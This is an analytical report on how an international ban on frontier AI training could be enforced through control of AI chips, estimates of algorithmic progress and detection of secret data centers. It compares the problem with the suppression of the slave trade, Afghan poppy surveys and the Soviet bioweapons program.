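Demand for frontier AI is so strong that a ban would have to work mainly by restricting supply. The scarce resource, in Nadelmann's sense, is the AI chip, a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications at once. These chips are a possible chokepoint, a scarce input from a few suppliers that governments could control to restrict the whole activity.

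### From the lithography machine to the power grid

Chipmaking begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*. This makes ASML the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to increase capacity by 30 percent in 2027. The Dutch government could stop new sales abroad by refusing export licenses. Machines already in use would keep running for a while, but their owners rely on ASML for upkeep. Servicing and upgrades made up almost 30 percent of the company's sales in the second quarter.

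Next, a fabrication plant turns the wafers into processors. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chipmaking, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by the research group Epoch AI. Its main rivals are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. TSMC already wants more EUV machines than it can get. An analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* expects TSMC to want about 45 machines in 2027 and to get 38 of the 88 available. A ban could require the three manufacturers to refuse orders for AI chips or to report every buyer.

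AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging.

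Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main packaging process, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor wafers. Phones, laptops and other products used most of the remaining wafers. A ban that restricted HBM or packaging would therefore disrupt ordinary computing far less than one that restricted processor fabrication.

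The four designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all American. Epoch AI notes that Google works with Broadcom, and Amazon with partners such as Marvell and Alchip. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Design needs engineers and software rather than huge plants, so a company could move it abroad more easily than a factory. But governments could make designers build controls into the chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests requiring that new chips work only if they prove their location. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft.

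Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and Barnett reports that the majority of AI chips are in the United States. He estimates that a frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Including cooling and networking, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Governments could refuse building permits or grid connections for such sites. Rationing electricity would work poorly, because every industrial country can generate that much. Large gas turbines come mainly from GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan, but they compete with many other sources of electricity.

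The United States has used this supply chain against China since October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has also kept EUV machines out of China. ASML may still sell some older lithography machines there, although heise online's *Lithography systems* reported that the company's Chinese revenue was likely to collapse in 2026. These controls show that governments can restrict the supply of chips, but their purpose is to keep American companies ahead. A ban would have to deny chips to those companies, which are the suppliers' best customers.

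### Uranium and drug ingredients

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which allowed the states that secured it to enforce rules and negotiate treaties. Its proposal is narrower than a ban, since it would keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states while the major powers go on competing and deter one another with threats of sabotage.

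Enriched uranium is scarce for physical reasons. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want that share raised to about 90 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. A skilled designer can use less, but there is a physical minimum. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous AI system.

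Better enrichment technology has weakened even the controls on uranium. Gas centrifuges fit in smaller plants and use a small fraction of the electricity that the older method did, so governments can hide enrichment more easily. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bombs, and Iran installed some of its centrifuges under a mountain.

AI chips also resemble the chemicals that traffickers use to make drugs, because most of their uses are lawful. Heroin makers need acetic anhydride, which other factories use to make aspirin and cigarette filters. A chip that could train a forbidden model can also run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Governments can control chips more easily, because far fewer companies can make AI chips than acetic anhydride. But they can't ban the chips without hurting lawful users.

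### Training with less compute

The main threat to the chokepoint is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given ability. Better training data usually counts as part of it. Suppose a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the House bill, is just large enough to produce a dangerous ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it will be

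10²⁵ / *r*ᵗ.

If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, the same ability will need about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. If it falls sixfold each year, the figure will be about 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. Either training run would be too small to trigger the freeze.

The smaller run also needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues would let anyone own, without monitoring, chips equal to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of their top speed, a typical rate, these chips would complete about 2 × 10²³ operations (FLOP) a year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 50 years with today's methods. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than two years. If the yearly gain were sixfold, they could do it in about twelve weeks.

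Estimates of the rate differ widely. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold each year. The 95 percent interval is about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The paper places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then compares models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, to estimate how much extra compute improves ability, and attributes the rest of the improvement to better methods. Only three model families had enough data. One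 implied a fourfold fall each year and another a twentyfold fall, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and finds that the compute required fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but acknowledges that the evidence is shoddy.

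The fastest estimates may exaggerate the danger to a ban. They measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that a larger model already has, and developers often do this by distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using about 3 percent of the compute. If a ban worked, nobody would have a more capable model to copy. But Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't fully explain it.

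A limit on training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which newer methods helped large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for large models. However, the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI notes that applying them to real models requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Even if the extrapolation holds, the results imply that the compute needed still falls about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow with approval.

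The case for compute as the chokepoint is strongest for frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most frontier progress to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared by all developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. But the compute needed for more modest abilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold over the same period. A ban could therefore slow the first appearance of a dangerous ability effectively but do little to stop others from reproducing it with far less compute a few years later.

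### Chips that governments can't find

New chips are easier to control than those already sold, because they come from a few plants, while sold chips may be in any country and may have changed hands several times. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Tracking 95 percent of the world's chips would not be enough if the untracked 5 percent could train a dangerous model.

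Smugglers have already evaded the American export controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. By Barnett's figures, 140,000 chips would be enough for at least one frontier training run if a single buyer collected them all, but they probably went to many buyers.

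Lawful sales add to the problem. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that governments expecting a ban might stockpile them. He also worries about distributed training, in which a developer trains one model across many small clusters, each within the legal limit. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would limit the memory of unmonitored clusters and the speed of the links between machines, but companies and independent groups keep publishing ways to train over slower links.

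China is also building its own supply chain. Its largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes processors for Huawei with older lithography machines by printing the finest layers in several passes, which costs more and ruins more chips. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026) lists an expansion by the Chinese memory maker CXMT and a new plant in Wuhan where its competitor YMTC will devote half the capacity to memory for HBM in 2027. Barnett thinks an entirely new way of making AI chips is unlikely in the near term, because new processes have taken decades to mature. But China is copying a known process, which should take less time.

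If China joined a ban, its chip plants would be one more set of large factories to control, but if it stayed out, they would eventually make the chokepoint useless. Export controls slow China's developers now, but they also give its government a strong reason to build those plants.

### Capability gained after training

A training threshold also misses compute used after training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get better results when they use more compute on each question. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first such models reached scores on some science and mathematics tests that would otherwise have required about ten times as much training compute. If this extra compute could make an existing model dangerous, governments would have to control how chips are used to run models as well as to train them. That is much harder, because a model that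 needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. A very large amount of reasoning would still need a large cluster, which the MIRI draft would already cover.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are the hardest case. The largest take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can recall them. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, applying better methods as they appear without paying for the original training again.

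Scher and colleagues would require approval for further training of existing models above 10²² FLOP and forbid it beyond 10²³. But someone using the 16 chips that anyone would be allowed to own could pass the lower threshold in less than three weeks and the higher one in about six months. Because the hardware limit would not prevent such violations, the limits on further training would rely on people obeying the law or on someone reporting those who don't.

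This matters less if the published models are too weak for that much extra training to make them dangerous. Barnett judges that current systems are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers release a model that is, controlling chip production will do little to contain it, so the timing of a ban matters as much as its threshold.

### The price of keeping compute scarce

Governments could respond to better methods by lowering the limits. If methods improved threefold each year, the allowance of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a top gaming card. Scher and colleagues reject limits that low because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

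Even a fixed allowance would affect more people over time. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that trend continued, the $500,000 set of chips would cost less than $9,000 after ten years, and many small businesses and hobbyists could own enough chips to need monitoring.

The alternative is to slow the improvement in methods. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to know who they are. Their draft would also restrict medium-sized runs to a list of approved techniques. This would burden universities and companies with harmless products, because their researchers would need permission to try a new method. If AI systems learned to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

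Controls on chip production could go further. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling existing chips and their supply chain, after which a government that broke the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so that people can still use current AI systems. Their draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process as advanced. Manufacturers have used the 28-nanometer process since about 2011, and the definition covers the main processors in most phones, laptops and new cars. A limit on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone would spare most of those products, but developers could still train more slowly on chips with ordinary memory, so it would only delay them.

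### How long the scarcity could last

Chips remain scarce in Nadelmann's sense as long as a developer needs more of them than it can get without the authorities noticing. Suppose a ban closed every unlicensed cluster larger than 16 H100s. If a dangerous system needs *N* FLOP when the ban begins, a small cluster could train one within a year after

log(*N* / (2 × 10²³)) / log *r* years.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so the table tries two starting points.

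| Yearly fall in required compute | Closest estimate | Years of scarcity from 10²⁵ FLOP | Years of scarcity from 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 3-fold | Study of 231 language models | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 20-fold | MIRI | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The most plausible range seems to be threefold to tenfold, which would keep compute scarce for roughly two to four years from the lower starting point and four to eight from the higher one. This assumes that China takes part, that nobody has hidden a large stock of chips, that no one releases a dangerous model, and that progress continues at a steady rate. Automated AI research could speed up progress, but the ban would probably slow it by stopping the large runs researchers use to test new methods.

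Those years could be enough for a short halt, but the MIRI researchers think a ban may have to last for decades. Even from the higher starting point, compute would stay scarce for thirty years only if the amount required fell by a factor of no more than about 1.3 a year. All current estimates of progress are much faster than that. A ban of that length would therefore depend on controlling research at least as much as chips.

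## Detecting secret AI training, slave ships and drug crops

Controls on chips and research will fail if governments can't find the people who evade them. For two centuries, navies, surveyors and spies have searched for forbidden ships, crops and laboratories, with very different rates of success.

### Slave ships and pirate harbors

Between 1808 and the 1860s, the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people. Traders took roughly 3.2 million captives from Africa over the same period, so the navy freed about one in twenty. It stopped a larger share of voyages, perhaps one in five, partly because it seized many ships before they had loaded any captives.

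At first, a warship with the right to board a slave ship could often seize it only if captives were aboard, so slave ships waited offshore with empty holds until the patrol had left. In 1835 Spain agreed that British officers could seize Spanish ships for their equipment alone, such as shackles, planks for an extra deck, or far more water casks than a crew needed. Most plans for detecting AI training likewise look for the chips, power supplies and cooling equipment it needs, because outsiders can't see the training itself.

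Losing one voyage in five did not ruin the slave traders. If a trader lost everything he had put into a captured voyage, he could still break even as long as his other voyages brought in

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

times their cost. Captives sold in Cuba and Brazil for several times their price on the African coast, so the navy's captures acted much like a tax.

The Atlantic slave trade ended when its last two large markets, Brazil and Cuba, closed. Landings of captives in Brazil collapsed after 1850 because of British force and a new Brazilian law. Cuba still received perhaps 25,000 captives in 1859. From 1862, a new Spanish governor there expelled slave traders and punished officials who took their bribes. British warships could also search American ships by then. Landings had stopped by about 1867. Officials on shore had an advantage over the patrols because every captive had to land and reach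 a buyer in territory those officials governed.

Pirates similarly depended on harbors to sell loot, repair ships and find recruits. Around 1717, hundreds of them used Nassau in the Bahamas. In 1718 Britain sent a governor, Woodes Rogers, with warships and an offer of pardons. Many pirates accepted, and the rest lost their base. By 1726 there were probably fewer than 200 pirates left in the Atlantic, down from about 2,000 a few years earlier.

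Somali pirates openly kept hijacked ships at anchor off known towns for months while they negotiated ransoms. Foreign navies could photograph the ships, but Somalia had no government able to arrest the pirates on shore. Recorded attacks fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013, mainly because navies patrolled the shipping lanes and shipowners hired armed guards.

### Poppy fields and germ laboratories

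UN surveyors estimate the Afghan poppy crop from satellite images of sample areas. They can tell poppy from wheat because the two look different when poppy flowers and after the harvest. The 2014 estimate had a margin of error of about 10 percent either way, far more than the roughly 1 percent of the crop that authorities destroyed that year.

The share of offenders a government stops equals the share it finds times the share of those it acts against. The Royal Navy acted against nearly every slave ship it could lawfully seize, but it found too few. The Afghan government knew roughly where the poppy was but destroyed almost none of it.

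Other governments had trouble both finding the Soviet biological weapons program and proving what it was for. The 1972 convention banning such weapons did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials hid much of the program inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medicines. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so satellite images of the plants proved little.

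In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this explanation plausible. The dispute lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Researchers then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory.

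Site visits helped even though the hosts obstructed them. In January 1991, after the defector Vladimir Pasechnik told Britain about the program, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites. They saw production capacity and explosive test chambers that made little sense for civilian medicine. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to such visits, and Western governments imposed no serious penalty because they wanted good relations with Moscow.

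As with a vaccine plant, it is hard to tell from outside whether an AI data center is breaking the rules, because the same chips can be used for forbidden or permitted work. A treaty on AI would therefore need inspectors who could go inside.

### Locating data centers by heat, power and construction

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of an AI treaty into three tasks: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for existing chips would fail first as dangerous training came to need less compute, because small sites look too much like ordinary buildings.

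A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so observers can often identify it by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, yet it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out.

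The owner of 1,000 chips can cool them with the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one open test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Scher and colleagues similarly rate satellites in the MIRI draft as very useful for finding 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000 and no use for 100.

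Electricity records have the same weakness. Data centers, unlike offices, draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit. But a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those customers, too many for inspectors to visit.

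Construction is easier to spot at the largest sites, which need substations and transmission lines. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit existing sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centers.

### How large a forbidden training run looks

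An H100 can in theory perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and in a typical training run it completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the House bill, would therefore take

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chip-days,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A thousand chips would finish it in 290 days. With cooling and networking they would draw 1 to 2 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest operating AI data center at about 946 megawatts.

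The table gives the number of H100s that would complete runs of different sizes in the same 290 days.

| Training run | H100 chips | Power | What an outside observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in the MIRI draft) | 100 | 0.1–0.2 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (threshold in the House bill) | 1,000 | 1–2 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 10–20 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building |
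| 10²⁷ FLOP | 100,000 | 100–200 MW | A large site with its own substation |

A government could hardly overlook a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could easily overlook one at either legal threshold. Detection is likely to get harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cite an estimate that the number of operations chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same run would need about a tenth of the power after five years. They also expect distributed training to become cheap enough for a determined government. Algorithmic progress would also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous run.

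### Counting chips and guarding them

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips and search for secret buildings only as a backup. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it is made and follow it to a declared site. Searching for data centers in general would also waste effort, since AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

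The MIRI draft sets deadlines for this. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site open to inspection. It would keep a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, updated at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and keep using it.

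Scher and colleagues' own timetable for finding the chips is slower. They expect to locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those of more than 100 by the hundredth. They expect the smallest clusters to take two years, well past the deadline.

Chips sold before the treaty are the hardest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, and about a thousand of those would be enough for the 290-day run at 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a thorough count with an error of 1 percent would miss about 200,000 chips. In one respect, chips are easier to track than nuclear material, which inspectors often have to weigh or measure in bulk, because each chip is a separate object that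 can carry its own number.

At a declared site, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register. If an owner had declared 20,000 chips and secretly removed 1,000, a check of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had removed only 100, the chance would be 26 percent. Because random checks could easily miss small removals, inspectors would also want cameras on the chips and guards at the exits.

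The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites and over 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or a door. It also compares buildings with their design plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes similar checks for data centers, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms full of chips. It adds that companies supplying other specialized data center equipment could help reveal undeclared sites.

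### Checking what the chips compute

Even a declared data center can run forbidden training, and can do so quickly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. A slave ship took weeks to cross the Atlantic and a poppy crop takes months to grow, so patrols and surveyors only had to check occasionally. Inspectors would have to monitor a large data center continuously.

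One method restricts the connections between chips. During training, chips must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model's weights. Chips running a finished model that answers questions in text need to exchange far less. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras without seeing the owner's code. But slow connections would hamper lawful models that handle images or video, and advances in distributed training could defeat the limits.

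Inspectors could also ask the owner to keep a record of everything the chips do, then repeat a sample of that work and compare the results. This requires access to the code and often to the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors would have to repeat the work in a data center that both sides trusted to keep the code and weights secret. No such facility exists, and building one could take years, because each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the hardware.

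Measuring electricity use reveals less about the owner's secrets, but a developer could disguise training as permitted work by slowing it slightly. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could make the method harder to evade by viewing the code once, while the chips did approved work, and recording the pattern of power use. After that, they would only need to check that the pattern had not changed.

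The most ambitious method is to seal each chip in a case with a small secure processor that would report or restrict what the chip does. If anyone opened the case, the chip would destroy itself. The device could enforce new rules as AI methods changed, and technicians could fit it to chips already in use. Both governments would first have to be convinced that it contained no hidden weaknesses.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use. They assumed political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and had low confidence in most of their estimates.

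| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are | Less than a year |
| Register and physical count | Whether declared chips are where the owner says | Less than a year |
| Guarded entrances and exits | Whether chips leave a site | Less than two years |
| Limits on connections | Whether chips can join a large training run | Minor changes to existing equipment |
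| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
| Repeating declared work | Whether the owner's records are true | Possibly years, to build a trusted data center |
| Secure processor in a sealed case | What each chip is doing | Two to five years |

Most of the methods that could work soonest require inspectors on site, and methods that don't need foreign inspectors would take years to develop. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security built into chips, and they still expected it to take two to five years. Until then, their draft would have inspectors switch off any chips they could not verify and keep checking that they stayed off. This is reliable, but it would also stop the permitted uses that the draft is meant to protect.

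All these checks are designed to detect training. Scher and colleagues think dangerous uses of a finished model, such as research on better AI, are much harder to detect. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. OpenAI has since claimed to have an automated research intern, so that judgment may be out of date.

### Spies, interviews and a project's staff

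When evidence from equipment is inconclusive, governments have to rely on people, as they did with Biopreparat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how an intelligence agency might search for secret work. The agency would first identify the people and organizations most likely to do forbidden research, then use informants and intercepted communications to find out what they were doing. Payments for rented chips or a burst of hiring could be further leads.

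The paper also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project or as chip buyers. Inspectors could interview researchers and people close to them, and better lie detection would make the answers more credible. Governments could offer asylum to employees who report a project and to their families.

AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, according to the paper. Data centers and chips are the only inputs that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few chips. A team looking for a more efficient training method could work in an ordinary office and run small experiments on unmonitored hardware.

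### A company's secret and a government's secret

A private company has to hide a secret training run from its own government as well as from foreigners. The government can require owners to report their chips, demand sales records, read electricity bills, question technicians and search buildings. Scher and colleagues expect such powers to work well on clusters as small as about 100 chips. The Spanish governor of Cuba had similar advantages over slave traders and eventually chose to use them.

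A government that hides its own project controls the same records and police, and it can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. Other countries would have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and whatever inspectors could see. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state worked hard at concealment, outsiders could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

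Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful against state projects, because even a secret project needs many people. That looks optimistic, given that the Soviet program's staff kept silent. The draft would also allow lighter inspections at sites that matter to national security. Armies and intelligence agencies would probably insist on this, but a government could most easily hide forbidden work at those sites.

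Challenge inspections, which one country can demand at another's suspicious site, are meant to close this gap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Under the MIRI draft, a council would have to approve the inspection. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. On its own, that rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation in the Security Council.

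Inspectors must also find a hidden run before it ends. If they have a chance *h* of finding it in any given month, a run of 290 days, or about nine and a half months, escapes them with probability

(1 − *h*)⁹·⁵.

With a 10 percent chance of discovery each month, the training run would finish undetected 37 percent of the time. With a 20 percent chance, it would do so 12 percent of the time. Either detection rate would have been a great success against slave ships. But each slave ship that got through carried a few hundred captives, whereas one sufficiently dangerous model could defeat the whole ban.

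If the project is private, the police can cut off its electricity on the day they find it. If the host government is behind it, other countries must persuade or force that government to stop. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then disrupt the project if those failed. Sanctions often take years to change a government's policy, but the training run would need less than ten months.

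## What Britain paid to end the slave trade, and what forgoing AI would cost

A ban can cost a country far more in forgone income than in inspections and patrols. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade shows how large a loss one country has accepted, and for how long.

### Sixty years of losses

In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost nearly 2 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died in it. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, counting only efforts that left the country's own citizens worse off on balance and that many of those citizens knew were doing so. For comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid, gave 1 percent of its national product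 between 1975 and 1996.

Kaufmann and Pape counted both what the government spent and what Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves and using their labor.

| Loss | Percent of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55 |
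| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as printed | 1.78 |

The eight lines add up to 1.95 percent. The difference from the table's total equals the West Africa line, which the total may leave out because the slave-trade line already includes goods sold there. The article doesn't show the calculations behind the table, so readers can't tell how far Kaufmann and Pape allowed for merchants finding other customers. A manufacturer who stopped selling cloth to Jamaica and sold it to India instead lost little, so the true cost may be lower.

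The table also includes the compensation Britain paid when it freed the slaves in its colonies, which Parliament decided to do in 1833, separately from ending the slave trade. The compensation was £20 million, or about 5 percent of a year's output, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The government borrowed the money and finished repaying it in 2015.

The patrols cost much less. Britain spent about £12 million on suppressing the foreign slave trade between 1816 and 1865, according to an estimate by David Eltis that the historian David Brion Davis cited in The New York Review of Books in 1988. One of the much larger figures in circulation is that the West Africa Squadron cost 2 percent of Britain's output. The historian Alan Lester traces it to campaigners for a naval memorial who mistook Kaufmann and Pape's total for the cost of the patrols.

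The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* reports that the patrols at their peak took half of all naval spending, or 1 to 2 percent of government expenditure. These figures can't both be true, because the whole navy took more than a tenth of government expenditure. Lester quotes more plausible figures from Eltis, that the patrols used about 15 percent of the warships in service and nearly 10 percent of the navy's men in the mid-1840s.

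The death count depends on who is included. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts naval deaths at more than 1,500. Kaufmann and Pape also include soldiers stationed in West Africa, members of inland expeditions and officials of the courts that tried captured ships. Disease killed most of them.

### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21 percent of voters. From 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in a national election, so either could lose power if the Dissenters turned against it.

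The Dissenters were willing to use this power. In 1841 the Whig government, whose party most of them supported, proposed to end the duties that favored sugar from British colonies. This would have let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. The abolitionists objected, 33 Whig members of Parliament deserted the government, and it fell.

Kaufmann and Pape call such an arrangement a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on one another's favorite bills. The antislavery members, nicknamed the Saints, agreed on little except slavery, so they had no other votes to trade. A party that adopted their cause gained popularity and legitimacy rather than votes on its own bills. Kaufmann and Pape expect such deals when leaders fear losing office and when the activists could plausibly support more than one party.

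The Dissenters had religious and political reasons for being willing to pay. Many believed that God would punish Britain for slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment. They also thought that the planters belonged to the same corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public office. Nadelmann attributed the power of moral campaigns to "cosmopolitan" views that treat all people as members of one society, but Kaufmann and Pape found much narrower loyalties. They also judged that contacts with foreign abolitionists contributed almost nothing, and that the link with revolutionary France set the British movement back by more than ten years.

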